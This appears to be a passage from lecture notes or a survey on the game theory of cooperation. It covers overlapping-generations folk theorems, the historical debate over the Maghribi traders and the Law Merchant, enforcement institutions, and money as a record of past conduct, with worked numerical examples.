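The table gives every year equal weight. If members discount the future, the newcomer is the most tempted to shirk, because the reward is three years away. Loyalty then requires a discount factor δ of at least about 0.47.

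Permanent members could all work every year and earn 2 each. Here the average is only 1.5, because nothing can make the oldest member work. Longer careers reduce the loss. If members stopped working for one year in forty instead of one in four, they would lose only a fortieth of what full cooperation would give them.

When work is harder, the group may have to require fewer years of it. If the effort of working subtracts 3.4 from a member's payoff, a newcomer required to work for three years can expect a total of 1.8 by doing so, but could get 2 by shirking immediately. If the requirement is only two years, the newcomer can expect 1.2 by working as required and 1 by shirking. Each extra year of required work means that more people are working at any time, so a newcomer can get more by shirking.

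Members may disagree about how long they should work. At a cost of 2.5, someone starting their third year would gain from cutting the requirement from three years to two. The other three members would lose, including the oldest, who benefits from the others' work. Dickson and Shepsle show that the youngest and oldest members always rank such arrangements the same way.

Laboratory evidence for the theory is weak. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* compared replacing the members of two-member organisations one at a time with replacing both at once. Newcomers responded to their organisation's history, as the theory predicts, but staggered replacement did not substantially increase cooperation.

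### Folk theorems for people who retire

Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves a folk theorem for organisations whose members come and go. Players can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if they live long enough and overlap for long enough. Smith (1992) also proves folk theorems for this setting in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*.

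The prisoner's dilemma shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a firm has two posts, and each holder serves for 2M rounds, the first M with a senior colleague and the last M with a junior one. The two cooperate in every round except the senior's last, when only the senior defects. Any other defection ends cooperation permanently.

A senior who cheats one round early gains g but loses the 1 + g they would have earned in the last round, so they end up worse off. The junior loses ℓ in the senior's last round, but then becomes the senior and earns M + g over the rest of their career. If M is at least 2 and players weigh all rounds equally, juniors keep cooperating as long as ℓ ≤ M. Cooperation therefore requires a long overlap when ℓ is large.

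With g = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1, the average payoff per round is about 0.78 if M is 2 and 0.996 if M is 100. It stays below 1 because each career includes one round of being exploited and one of exploiting someone else. Permanent players who are patient enough can cooperate in every round.

In other respects, Kandori's theorem is stronger than those for permanent players. It doesn't require full dimensionality, because staggered departures help to separate players' total payoffs even when everyone alive receives the same amount in each period. Suppose Ann leaves after this year and Bob after next year. If everyone alive receives 0 this year and 2 next year, instead of 1 each year, Ann loses 1 and Bob, if he is patient, loses nothing.

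The theorem also holds when the one-shot game has only one equilibrium. Folk theorems for games with a known end often assume several, so that players can reward each other in the last round by choosing a better one. In an organisation, younger members can provide the reward instead.

### When newcomers know only the recent past

As Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris point out in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (2013), Kandori and Smith assume that newcomers know everything that happened before they arrived. In *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (1998), Bhaskar examines what happens if newcomers know less.

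In Bhaskar's model, people live for two periods. The young have food that won't keep, and the old have none. Suppose giving food lowers a young person's payoff by 1 and raises an old person's by 2. Everyone would like to give when young and receive when old, but only the next generation can reward them for giving. With full information, the threat that nobody will ever give again after a refusal is enough to keep the young giving.

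Now suppose young people know only whether the current old person gave. They are supposed to help those who gave and refuse those who didn't. Cara meets Ben, who refused. If she refuses him, the next young person will see only that she refused, and will refuse her too. If she helps him, she gives up 1 now and receives 2 later. So she helps him, and Ben escapes punishment.

A longer memory doesn't solve the problem. If everyone can see the last ten decisions, the next generation won't see the oldest one, so today's young have no reason to respond to it. The same reasoning then applies to each of the other nine in turn, as it did for lenders who could see the exact dates of old defaults, so giving earns no reward.

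The argument assumes that people do the same thing whenever their own incentives are the same. Bhaskar shows that it can fail when people choose at random. Suppose young people always help someone who gave, and toss a coin to decide whether to help someone who refused. Refusing saves 1 but cuts the chance of receiving 2 from certainty to one half, an average loss of 1. A young person is therefore indifferent between giving and refusing, and willing to follow the plan. If everyone follows it, everyone gives. Other probabilities can sustain lower levels of giving, so a version of the folk theorem holds.

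This equilibrium breaks down if people differ, however slightly, in their cost of giving. Suppose each young person's cost is slightly above or below 1, and nobody else can observe it. Someone with a cost of 0.99 prefers to give, and someone with a cost of 1.01 prefers to refuse. The old person's past behavior changes neither the cost of giving nor the reward for it, so it no longer affects the decision. Young people then help those who refused as often as those who gave, so nobody has a reason to give, and giving stops.

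Game theorists often justify random strategies by saying that unseen differences like these make people's choices look random to others. That justification doesn't work here, because the differences would have to make people treat givers and refusers differently.

Bhaskar and colleagues extend the result to any game in which people act one at a time and everyone, except possibly one person, has a short life and limited knowledge of the past. In equilibria that survive small random changes in payoffs, people respond only to what directly affects present or future payoffs, not to past conduct itself.

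But when several people act at once, each may respond to the past simply because the others do. In the four-member organisation, cooperation can be sustained even if newcomers know only what happened last year. Junior members, those in their first three years, can work if all three of last year's junior members worked, and otherwise shirk. After someone shirks, no one can restore cooperation alone, since the others will shirk this year and everyone will see that next year. Each junior member therefore strictly prefers to shirk, and sufficiently small changes in payoffs don't alter this.

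In *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, Yoon (2001) proves that cooperation is impossible in certain classes of games if newcomers can see only recent history.

Less precise information can make giving possible again. In an example from Bhaskar and colleagues, people learn only how many of the last two young people gave, and give only if both did. Someone who sees a total of one can reasonably conclude that the most recent person refused, because otherwise that person broke the rule by giving after an earlier refusal. The next person then can't see a total of two and won't reward a gift made now, so refusing is strictly better. If people could see who had refused, they would sometimes want to restart the giving, and the threat to stop would not be credible. But the arrangement is fragile because one refusal ends giving permanently.

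A community labour union studied in *On the Mechanics of Human Cooperation* (Kandori and Obayashi, 2014) may have found its own way to sustain cooperation as members come and go. Its structure closely resembles an overlapping-generations game. The union had resolved about 3,000 labour disputes, although members could observe very little of each other's conduct. The paper identifies a simple code of conduct that could sustain cooperation under these conditions. The founders had set up the union because they needed cooperation, but they did not know how they would sustain it.

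### Telling successors what happened

Newcomers could instead learn about the past from the people they replace. Lagunoff and Matsui (2004), in *Organizations and overlapping generations games*, study several interacting organisations whose managers come and go. New managers know nothing about events before their arrival except what their predecessors tell them, and nobody can verify those messages.

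A manager who is about to leave gains nothing from informing a successor, so they stay silent if communicating is even slightly burdensome. Lagunoff and Matsui show that a folk theorem then holds only if managers care at least somewhat about their successors. If messages are public, the theorem holds when either the burden is small enough or managers care enough about their successors.

Caring about a successor can also undermine cooperation. A manager who has cheated another organisation might want to hide it to protect the successor from punishment. The equilibria in the folk theorem therefore need special sanctions, some of which are imposed long after both the cheater and the victim have left.

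When several managers report on the past, they may all prefer to hide the same event. Suppose two organisations respond to cheating by defecting against each other permanently. Both would be better off if their next managers believed that nothing had happened, so neither has a reason to pass on the information that the punishment depends on.

Anderlini and Lagunoff (2005), in *Communication in dynastic repeated games*, find that truthful reporting in such cases requires a "neutral historian", someone with no stake in the result who checks the others' reports. They also consider cases where the past leaves evidence that the current generation can hide only if everyone agrees. Punishments can then last if at least one person benefits from them. For example, if an offender has to cooperate while the victim defects, the victim gains from the punishment and has a reason to veto a cover-up.

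### A record that lasts for one more meeting

Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, find that even a single yes-or-no record can discipline people who interact only twice. Everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma once when young against an old person and once when old against a young person. Someone who defects against a cooperator when young carries a stigma that their next partner can see.

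Some people are honest and cooperate with anyone whose record is clear, but defect against anyone with a stigma. The rest are strategic and always defect when old. Each strategic person's loss from being cheated, ℓ, is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. When young, strategic people defect against anyone with a stigma, who must also be strategic and will therefore defect too. Defecting spares them the loss and leaves their own record clear, so punishment doesn't have the problem it had in Bhaskar's model.

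A strategic young person who meets someone with a clear record doesn't know whether that person is honest. Let h be the chance that they are, and let q be the chance that a young person cooperates with an old person whose record is clear. Against an honest partner, defecting gains g now but forfeits (1 + g)q later. Against a strategic partner, cooperating loses ℓ and does nothing for the record. The young person therefore cooperates if

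h[(1 + g)q − g] ≥ (1 − h)ℓ.

People who have less to lose from being cheated are therefore more willing to cooperate. With g = 0.5, no strategic young person cooperates if at most a third of the population is honest, and all of them cooperate with clear partners if at least half the population is honest. If 40% are honest, strategic young people with a loss below about 0.41 cooperate. An old person with a clear record then has a 47% chance of being honest, rather than 40%, because some strategic old people have a stigma.

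If g is at most about 0.62, there is only one equilibrium for any share of honest people. If g is larger, the outcome can depend on expectations, because a clear record is worth more when more young people will reward it. When g = 2 and 60% of people are honest, it is stable for only the honest young people to cooperate, because a clear record is then worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, less than the 2 gained by defecting against a cooperator. It is also stable for all young people to cooperate, because a clear record is then worth 3.

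A tipping point lies between them. If 55% of people are honest, strategic young people move towards full cooperation only if they expect more than about 45% of their strategic peers to cooperate. If 65% are honest, they need to expect only about 6%. Li and Lukyanov warn against reading this lower tipping point as a decline in cooperation, because it makes the cooperative outcome easier to reach.

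Clearing records makes strategic young people less willing to cooperate. In the example with g = 0.5 and 40% honest, a one-in-ten chance that a stigma disappears before the next meeting reduces the share of strategic young people who cooperate with clear partners from 41% to 17%. If the chance is one in six or higher, none do. Forgiveness was useful in earlier models because honest players sometimes acquired a bad record by mistake. In this model they never do, so clearing a record only helps people who deserved the stigma.

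## Medieval merchants: the Maghribi traders and the Law Merchant

Economists often cite two groups of medieval merchants as evidence that community enforcement has worked in practice. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) describes eleventh-century traders who used a shared reputation to keep their overseas agents honest. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast 1990) models a judge who cannot enforce judgments but can tell merchants whom to avoid. Historians dispute both accounts.

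### Why an uninvolved merchant joins a boycott

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the western part of the Muslim world, mainly North Africa and Sicily. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could avoid a voyage by sending goods to another trader in Palermo, who would sell them for him. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

In Greif's account, the traders prevented this by forming a "coalition". Members hired only each other as agents, shared news by letter, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheat sent out goods of his own, other members could cheat him without damaging their reputations.

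Greif argues that even a merchant who had lost nothing would turn away a capable agent whom others were boycotting, because the agent would have less future employment to lose and so would need a higher wage to stay honest. This holds even if merchants don't believe that he has a bad character and nobody punishes a merchant who hires him.

Suppose an agent can steal 100 instead of collecting his wage for the year. If he steals, his employer dismisses him. The discount factor δ is 0.9. Each year, one agent in five loses his post through no fault of his own, perhaps because his merchant goes bankrupt. An unemployed agent with a good name has a 50% chance of finding a new post each year, while a known cheat has none. Unemployed agents earn nothing.

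An agent with a good reputation will stay honest for a wage of about 12. A known cheat, if hired, would keep his post only until the first misfortune, so a wage of W would be worth W/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) to him in total. To keep him honest, this total must be at least 100, which requires a wage of at least 28. A merchant therefore saves about 16 a year by hiring an agent with a good reputation instead.

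If merchants ignored how agents had treated others, a past cheat would have the same prospects as any other agent and would cost no more to hire. But every agent would then need a wage of 64 to stay honest, because a dismissed cheat could soon find another post. The expectation that merchants will ignore past cheating is therefore self-fulfilling, as is the expectation that they will refuse to hire cheats. Greif argues that the Maghribis expected merchants to refuse and that the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa did not, so the Genoese relied more on courts and on the threat of losing a particular employer.

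The coalition also had a way to deter agents near the end of their careers from cheating. Sons inherited their fathers' membership, so an old man who cheated would harm his family.

The wage argument fits Maghribi practice imperfectly. Bernstein (2019) points out in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* that these traders mostly exchanged services of equal value instead of paying wages. Greif suggested to her that a merchant could reward his agent by doing more for him in return. But the agent would then owe more services in return, so it is hard to see how he could gain.

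### A judge who keeps a list

A boycott requires merchants to know whom to avoid. Milgrom and colleagues consider traders who never learn this on their own. The traders form two endless lines moving in opposite directions, so they never meet the same person twice and cannot affect how future partners behave. Even contagion therefore fails to deter cheating, and everyone cheats.

The model then adds a judge who can establish the truth about any dispute but can't force anyone to pay. Each round has five steps:

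1. Each trader may pay a fee, Q, to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two play the prisoner's dilemma.
3. A trader may complain of being cheated, at a cost of C, but only if he paid for a query in the first step.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages of J.
5. The cheat either pays or goes on a permanent list. Paying costs him P, which may be more than J if, for example, he has to sell land to raise the money.

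Two traders deal honestly if both have paid for a query and neither is on the list. Otherwise both defect, which amounts to refusing to trade. This is an equilibrium if every step is worthwhile for the person who has to take it:

| Decision | What the trader weighs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay for a query** | The fee against one round of honest trade | Q ≤ 1 |
| **Deal honestly** | The gain from cheating against the cost of the judgment | P ≥ g |
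| **Complain** | The damages against the cost of complaining | J ≥ C |
| **Pay the judgment** | The cost of paying against all future trade | P ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) |

The judgment must be large enough to deter cheating and make complaints worthwhile, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay it than leave the market.

In the Law Merchant model, traders pay for queries even when everyone is honest, because the judge hears complaints only from those who have paid for one. A trader who skips the fee has no protection, and his partner will cheat him. In Ahn and Suominen's model of gossip, by contrast, buyers stop gathering information when everyone is honest because they have no use for it.

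The judge needs to list only unpaid judgments because a cheat who pays has already lost at least as much as he gained. Nobody else has to punish him, so future partners don't need to know what he did. Traders also don't need to explain why they defected against someone on the list. A listed trader has no reason to pay for a query and therefore can't complain, so defecting against him never damages anyone's record.

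In equilibrium, nobody complains or pays damages, so each trader pays only the query fee Q and earns an average payoff of 1 − Q. The system requires little more patience than free, accurate labels would. Suppose g = 0.2, a query and a complaint each cost 0.1, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. The discount factor must then be at least 0.18, compared with 1/6 for the Good and Bad labels described earlier.

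The system can deter cheating even when the temptation is much larger. In the most extreme example from Milgrom and colleagues, cheating gains six times the profit from an honest deal, the fee is a third of that profit, and complaining costs three times that profit. Half of any payment is again lost, so a cheat must pay six times the profit for the victim to cover the cost of complaining. At δ = 0.9, future trade is also worth six times the profit to the cheat, so he is just willing to pay.

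### When the judge is corrupt

A judge who keeps the only list could threaten to add an honest trader's name to it unless the trader pays a bribe. The trader can't warn anyone else. Milgrom and colleagues show that the trader may still refuse if he expects that paying once will mean paying in every later round. If he refuses, he loses one round of trade and the judge loses a fee. A judge who expects traders to refuse has no reason to make the threat.

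However, this works only for somewhat smaller gains from cheating, at most about 5.3 instead of 6 when δ = 0.9. A trader who expects endless extortion has nothing to lose by giving up future trade, so he could pay the bribe, cheat his current partner and never trade again. In the extreme example, that would earn him 6.67 minus the bribe, while refusing is worth 6, so the judge could collect any bribe below 0.67.

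Milgrom and colleagues expect it to be harder to stop a judge from hiding an unpaid judgment. A trader who hasn't paid could make a large profit by appearing honest for one more deal, and could offer the judge a share. They don't solve this problem.

### Did merchants have judges of their own?

The model takes its name from the Law Merchant, a body of commercial rules that merchants supposedly developed and applied themselves. Milgrom and colleagues write that by the end of the eleventh century it governed most commercial dealings in Europe. Their main example is the Champagne fairs in France, which dominated international trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. The fairs admitted only people in good standing, so merchants there didn't have to query a judge before each deal.

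In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, the law professor Emily Kadens rejects the general story. She argues that medieval commerce had little room for a specialised law and that merchants hardly needed one, because their trading arrangements were well developed and local governments protected their legal rights. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015) disputes the main example, stating that the Champagne fairs had no private judges and that a public court operated throughout each fair.

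These objections weaken the paper's historical account more than its model. Milgrom and colleagues allow for a judge who is a local official, and they mention that the fairs jailed cheats. The model depends on the judge being unable to reach a merchant who has already gone home. A public court could have the same problem, and could also respond by excluding debtors from the next fair. But if local governments enforced debts against absent merchants effectively, the fairs are a poor example of trade that depended on reputation.

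### What the Maghribi letters show

Most evidence about the Maghribi traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a Fustat synagogue where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. Moshe Gil published 818 documents by and about the traders, mainly letters between merchants and agents.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) argue in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* that these documents contradict Greif. Traders registered partnerships in Jewish courts, sued each other there, and sometimes also used Muslim courts. One merchant had a court certify all the letters from his dead partner, in three copies, to prove that the partner had owed him money.

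Greif (2012) replies in *The Maghribi traders* that he never denied that the traders used courts, but he doubts that courts could keep a distant agent honest. Of the 745 documents in Gil's main collection, at most six are court records that might concern disputes with agents. He compares these with 13 legal cases about the estates of agents who died abroad. A trader could die abroad only once but worked with many agents over his life, so lawsuits against agents must have been rare.

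Greif recognises that lawsuits could also have been rare because the threat of one was enough, so he looks at what the courts could do. Jewish courts awarded no damages, charged no interest on late payments, and struggled to track down people who moved away. One trader spent about ten years trying to get accounts or money from a partner before he started a case in 1085. This evidence supports Greif better than the number of lawsuits does, although it comes from only a few disputes.

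Edwards and Ogilvie also cite partnerships with Muslims, which they think would have been impossible if only the coalition prevented cheating. Greif counts at most ten Muslim partners and agents among at least 550 associates. In Genoa, by contrast, outsiders sent or carried at least 18% of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. Greif's theory predicts a small number of outsiders. They have no reputation to lose within the group, so they cost more to keep honest, but an especially profitable deal can cover the extra cost.

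Direct evidence of a boycott consists of five cases. In 1055, Abun ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem complained in a letter that people everywhere accused him of taking a Maghribi's money and that a correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters. Greif concludes that traders as far away as Sicily cut ties with him. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the letter mentions only one merchant who had stopped writing, that its recipient was in Alexandria, and that the accusation may have concerned an inheritance. They also interpret a reference to a "court" to mean that Abun faced legal charges. Greif objects that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather, and cites another letter in which Abun wrote that nobody would go into business with him.

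The case of Yahya ben Musa, a Tunisian trader, is more informative. A merchant in Egypt accused him of withholding money and sent a legal document authorising someone to act against him. When the news spread, people who owed Yahya money refused to pay. Edwards and Ogilvie emphasise that a legal document led to these refusals and that a judge helped to end them. Greif emphasises that earlier appeals to the court had failed, and that the accuser threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west". Both readings fit a system in which courts publicised disputes and the community applied pressure, much as in the Law Merchant model.

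A letter from the Sicilian trader Khalluf ben Musa is harder to reconcile with a strict boycott. He told his partner that he would never have worked with him if he had listened to what people said, so he had evidently heard the rumours and traded with him anyway.

None of the five cases shows the whole community shunning a cheat. But if the threat of a boycott worked, boycotts would seldom have happened, so their absence from the letters is only weak evidence against the theory. Greif also tests the theory indirectly. When a trader's reputation is known throughout the community, someone who trades on his own account makes a safer agent, because other traders can withhold what they owe him if he cheats. Greif finds that 71% of regular Maghribi traders acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% in Genoa.

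He also notes that about 15% of the text of the Maghribi letters is about other traders' behavior, while later Genoese merchants rarely shared such information. But some of this Genoese evidence dates from the sixteenth century, so it is a weak guide to how the two groups differed 400 or 500 years earlier. Edwards and Ogilvie also point to German, Dutch and Italian merchants who used friends and relatives to put pressure on business partners, which makes the Maghribis look less unusual.

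Slow communication is another difficulty. Edwards and Ogilvie mention two brothers in Algeria who wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Greif replies that merchants don't all have to hear about a cheat immediately, as long as they can find out about an agent before hiring him. Even so, a cheat could have kept finding work until the news reached the merchants who might hire him.

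The historian Jessica Goldberg takes a position between the two. In *Making Reputation Work* (2011), she argues that the business community helped enforce agreements as a group, but not in the way Greif proposed. Bernstein reports that Goldberg, in her 2012 work, found no evidence that the community ever excluded an established merchant or had the power to do so, and called reputation "a very minor plank" on top of markets and law. Greif quotes Goldberg's 2005 dissertation, in which she gave the merchant community a larger role in disciplining agents.

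Bernstein read about 200 of the letters and suggests that reputation could have worked without a coalition. Traders in each city knew each other well, and enough of them had contacts elsewhere for news to cross the Mediterranean in a few steps. Merchants could then have avoided cheats individually, without fixed membership or the power to expel anyone. This explanation fits the trade with outsiders and the lack of formal exclusions, but it only shows what the network made possible. The letters don't show how often merchants acted on what they heard.

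### Community punishment or specialised enforcers

Milgrom and colleagues suggest that states eventually took over enforcement because they could do it more cheaply. If officials can seize a cheat's property, traders don't have to pay for information before every deal. But the officials need a reason to do their job.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, study a community in which producers contribute to each other's welfare and specialised enforcers can punish those who don't. Punishing also hurts the enforcers, but they do it because they benefit from the producers' cooperation, and all producers stop cooperating if an enforcer fails to punish someone.

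When enforcers are effective enough, the best arrangement is for them to punish a shirker once, as harshly as they are willing to, after which everyone immediately cooperates again. Ostracising the shirker as well would reduce future cooperation and leave the enforcers with less reason to punish.

Suppose there are three producers and one enforcer, with a discount factor of δ = 0.5. Each producer gives up 1 per round to provide 1 to everyone else, so the enforcer receives 3 and each producer nets 1. Cooperation from the next round on is worth 3 to the enforcer, so the enforcer will give up as much as 3 to punish a shirker. If the group also excludes the shirker for the next round, the shirker loses another 0.5 after discounting, but future cooperation is then worth only 2.5 to the enforcer.

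| Harm to the shirker per unit spent | Enforcer alone | Enforcer and exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 6 | 5.5 |
| **0.5** | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Exclusion weakens the total punishment in the first case and strengthens it in the second. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove more generally that communities with effective enforcers should let only the enforcers punish ordinary members, while those with weaker enforcers should add some community punishment. Even when people see only what happens in their own matches, punishment by enforcers does better than pure contagion if the enforcers are effective enough or everyone is patient enough.

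Enforcers also make cooperation less vulnerable to mistakes. Under contagion, one accidental defection is enough to start a collapse. With enforcers, a collapse starts only if a producer shirks by mistake and an enforcer then fails to respond. If each happens one time in a thousand, a given producer will trigger a collapse about once in a million rounds instead of once in a thousand.

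## Money as a substitute for a record of past conduct

Unlike judges, enforcers and gossips, someone who accepts a token as payment doesn't need to know who did what, because having a token suggests that the payer has helped somebody before. Economists therefore describe money as a simple record of past conduct, but they disagree about whether strangers need it to cooperate.

### Helping in exchange for a token

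The usual model is a helping game. In every round, N people meet in random pairs, and a coin toss decides which of the two can help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the other person's by a larger amount, b. If everyone always helped, each person's payoff would average (b − c)/2 per round. In a single meeting, however, the helper gets nothing in return, so nobody helps.

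M of the N people now get one token each. The tokens are useless in themselves, and nobody can hold more than one. People help only in exchange for a token, so someone who refuses to help a token holder has nothing to pay with later. Others then refuse to help this person because they would lose c by helping and get nothing in return. Under first-order records, a justified refusal could damage the punisher's own record, but here it has no such effect.

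A token holder can spend the token when they need help and meet someone without a token. The chance of this in any round is

s = ½ × (N − M)/(N − 1).

Consider someone who helps once, spends the token at the first opportunity and never helps again. This person gives up c now and receives b later, after a random wait. Discounting for the wait, the later benefit is worth b × δs/(1 − δ + δs). Helping is worthwhile if this is at least c, or

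δ ≥ c/(c + s(b − c)).

Camera and Gioffré (2013) derive the same threshold in *Game-Theoretic Foundations of Monetary Equilibrium*. In *Social Norms and Monetary Trading*, Carmona (2000) considers a single token. In that case, for any population size, s is exactly ½ and the condition becomes δ ≥ 2c/(b + c).

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, so that universal help would give everyone a payoff of 1 per round. With one token in a population of a thousand, δ must be at least 0.5, but only one request in a thousand succeeds. If half the people hold tokens, s is about ¼ and the threshold rises to about 0.67. About a quarter of requests then succeed, the most this arrangement can achieve. With fewer tokens, too many people can't pay, and with more, too many potential helpers already have a token and no use for another.

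Letting people save several tokens helps, but only up to a point. *Memory and the Limits of Money* (Wiseman, 2013) shows that with a fixed stock of indivisible money, payoffs stay below full efficiency however patient people are, because at any time some people have none. A larger stock can narrow the gap, but for any level of patience, too much money stops trade. At δ = 0.9, for example, nobody in the helping game would work for a sixth token. They couldn't spend it until the sixth time they needed help, which is at least twelve rounds away on average, and a benefit of 3 that far off is worth only about 0.9 now. With more than five tokens per person, everyone would eventually have enough and stop helping.

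### Whatever money can do, memory can do

Kocherlakota compares money with memory in *Money is Memory* (1996; journal version 1998). Memory means that each person knows the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or through a chain of other people. He proves that with memory, people can achieve any outcome they can achieve with money.

Suppose people give up their tokens but know the full history. They can work out who would have held a token and label those people Good and everyone else Bad. A Bad person helps a Good one, and the two swap labels. Being Good is worth exactly as much as holding a token was, so anyone willing to work for a token is also willing to work for the label.

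The converse can fail because memory also allows more generous arrangements. Everyone can help whenever asked, under the threat that all help will stop if anyone refuses. In the example, this requires only δ ≥ 0.5 and yields a payoff of 1 per round, four times as much as giving tokens to half the population. People with no tokens can still get help if they have never refused to give it.

Economists had already used random matching to explain why people accept useless objects as payment. In the best-known models, by Kiyotaki and Wright, people specialise so that no two of them want each other's goods. In the lecture notes *Money Is Memory*, Dentler (2026) works through a version in which the French make wine but want cigarettes, the Greeks make cigarettes but want paper, and the Swedes make paper but want wine. No two people can barter, but a French person can sell wine to a Swede for money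 and then buy cigarettes from a Greek.

In Dentler's version, half the people start with one unit of money. If the producer of a good loses a fifth of what its consumer gains, monetary trade requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.6, while a full record of past conduct sustains gifts between all suitable partners when δ is at least 0.43. At δ = 0.7, everyone has a lifetime payoff of 0.89 with the record. With money, the payoff is 0.41 for someone who starts with a unit and 0.03 for someone who starts without one.

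### Do anonymous strangers need money?

Monetary theorists call money essential if it lets people achieve something they could not achieve without it. Many of their models have infinitely many anonymous people, so someone who refuses to produce for another person is never punished for it. Without money, nobody in these models would produce anything for anyone else. In a finite population, however, refusals can spread by contagion until they reach the person who started them, and this can serve as a punishment.

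Carmona shows that sufficiently patient people can help each other in every match if a refusal sets off contagion. This gives everyone a higher payoff than a single token does. *Social norms and money* (Araujo, 2004) likewise finds that a norm of giving can replace money in a finite population, but for a given δ the norm breaks down once the population is large enough. Greater specialisation can also undermine it.

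The table compares the arrangements for b = 3 and c = 1. The contagion thresholds are approximate and cover only the incentive to help in the first place.

| Arrangement | δ needed, 1,000 people | δ needed, 1 million people | Requests for help that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full memory** | 0.50 | 0.50 | All |
| **Contagion** | 0.94 | 0.97 | All |
| **Tokens for half the people** | 0.67 | 0.67 | A quarter |

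Defection spreads more slowly here than in the prisoner's dilemma because a defector passes it on only when it is their turn to help. The number of defectors at first grows by about half each round instead of doubling. Until most people have stopped helping, the original defector keeps receiving help without giving any. By contrast, someone who refuses to work for a token lacks that token the next time they need help, whatever the population size.

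Carmona's second argument for money is that it withstands disturbances. If everyone refuses to help for one round, the tokens stay where they are and trade can resume in the next. Under simple contagion, the same round would end all help permanently. Kandori's labels also recover from mistakes and work in populations of any size, but partners have to be able to see them, and people with bad labels would want to hide them. Tokens avoid this problem because their holders want to show them.

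Even a large population may not need money if people sometimes gather in one place. In *Contagion Equilibria in a Monetary Model*, Aliprantis, Camera and Puzzello (2007) study Lagos and Wright's standard model, in which people alternate between random private meetings and a market that everyone attends. If a producer cheats someone in a private meeting, the victim produces nothing at the next market. Everyone sees this and stops producing for good.

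The whole population learns of the cheating so quickly that the patience needed doesn't depend on the population's size. Patient people can achieve the efficient outcome without money, which shows that anonymity and random pairing alone don't make money essential. But this requires people to notice what one individual does, however large the market is. Aliprantis and colleagues acknowledge that even a little noise in these observations makes the arrangement fail.

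Money may be unnecessary even when most people's pasts are unknown. *Limited memory and the essentiality of money* considers a large finite population in which only some people have public histories. However small that share is, a social norm can achieve the best outcome without money at any population size.

### Taking the help and keeping the token

The case for money in large populations assumes that help and payment change hands together or not at all. Camera and Gioffré drop this assumption. In their model, the helper decides whether to help while the other person decides whether to pay, so either can take what the partner offers and give nothing in return.

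In the example with δ = 0.9 and tokens for half the people, a buyer who keeps the token gains about 1.64 in future payoff. A helper who takes the token without helping saves 1. With money, there are then two temptations to cheat instead of one. To deter both, Camera and Gioffré have anyone who experiences a broken exchange refuse to trade from then on, so punishment again spreads by contagion. They prove that for a given δ, this kind of monetary trade also fails once the population is large enough.

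They conclude that money and enforcement complement each other, and suggest that as settlements grew, money may have spread mainly in communities that could already enforce a simple exchange. They also note that money has outperformed gift-giving in laboratory experiments where the exchange was enforced.

This objection is more damaging for some kinds of trade than for others. A shopkeeper can keep the goods until the customer pays cash, so neither has much chance to cheat. The eBay buyers described at the start also had money, but they paid before receiving the goods, so they still needed a record of the seller's conduct.

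### What money leaves out

Even when every exchange is honest, the lack of a token is weak evidence of how someone has behaved. A person without one may have refused to help, may have helped many times and just spent the last token, or may have had no opportunity to earn one. Potential helpers treat all these people alike. In the example with tokens for half the people, half of all requests fail because the person asking has no token, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

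A list of past actions can have a similar defect. In *Money versus Memory II*, Araujo and Camargo (2009) consider people who live for two periods. Each young person meets an old person but sometimes has no opportunity to help. If the list shows only whether people helped, the next generation can't tell those who refused from those who never had the chance. Helping both groups would remove the incentive to help, but refusing both would punish people who had done nothing wrong.

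Money can solve this problem. Suppose each old person gives a token to any young partner who helped or had no chance to help, but not to one who refused. The young then grow old with a token unless they have done something wrong, and sufficiently patient people help whenever they can. This doesn't contradict Kocherlakota's theorem, because his definition of memory includes people's past opportunities as well as their actions.

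The old are willing to give tokens away because they will never need them again, but people with longer lives would rather keep them. Araujo and Camargo describe a later result by Kocherlakota that overcomes this problem with perfectly divisible money. The decimal digits of each person's balance encode their entire history, so a partner can see whether they have ever refused. This shows what money could record in principle, though nobody uses a bank balance this way.

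### Tokens as evidence

Tokens can also convey information through someone who would rather suppress it. In *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks*, Wolitzky (2015) considers people connected in a line. Ann and Carol each deal only with Bob, so if Bob cheats Ann, Carol can learn of it only from him.

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.5 and each relationship is a prisoner's dilemma that gives Bob a payoff of 1 per round while both sides cooperate. If he loses one relationship, he therefore loses 1 in future payoff. He can gain 1.5 by cheating Ann and 0.3 by cheating Carol. If only Ann punishes him for cheating her, he gains more than he loses. If Carol would punish him too, he gains at most 1.8 by cheating both at once and loses 2, so he stays honest. But talk can't make Carol's threat effective, because Bob can always tell her that he treated Ann well.

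Tokens can substitute for a record of past conduct. Ann gives Bob a token whenever he cooperates with her, and Carol cooperates only if Bob first gives her a token. Bob can't hand over a token he doesn't have, whatever he claims about his past. In effect, he earns money from Ann and uses it to buy Carol's cooperation.

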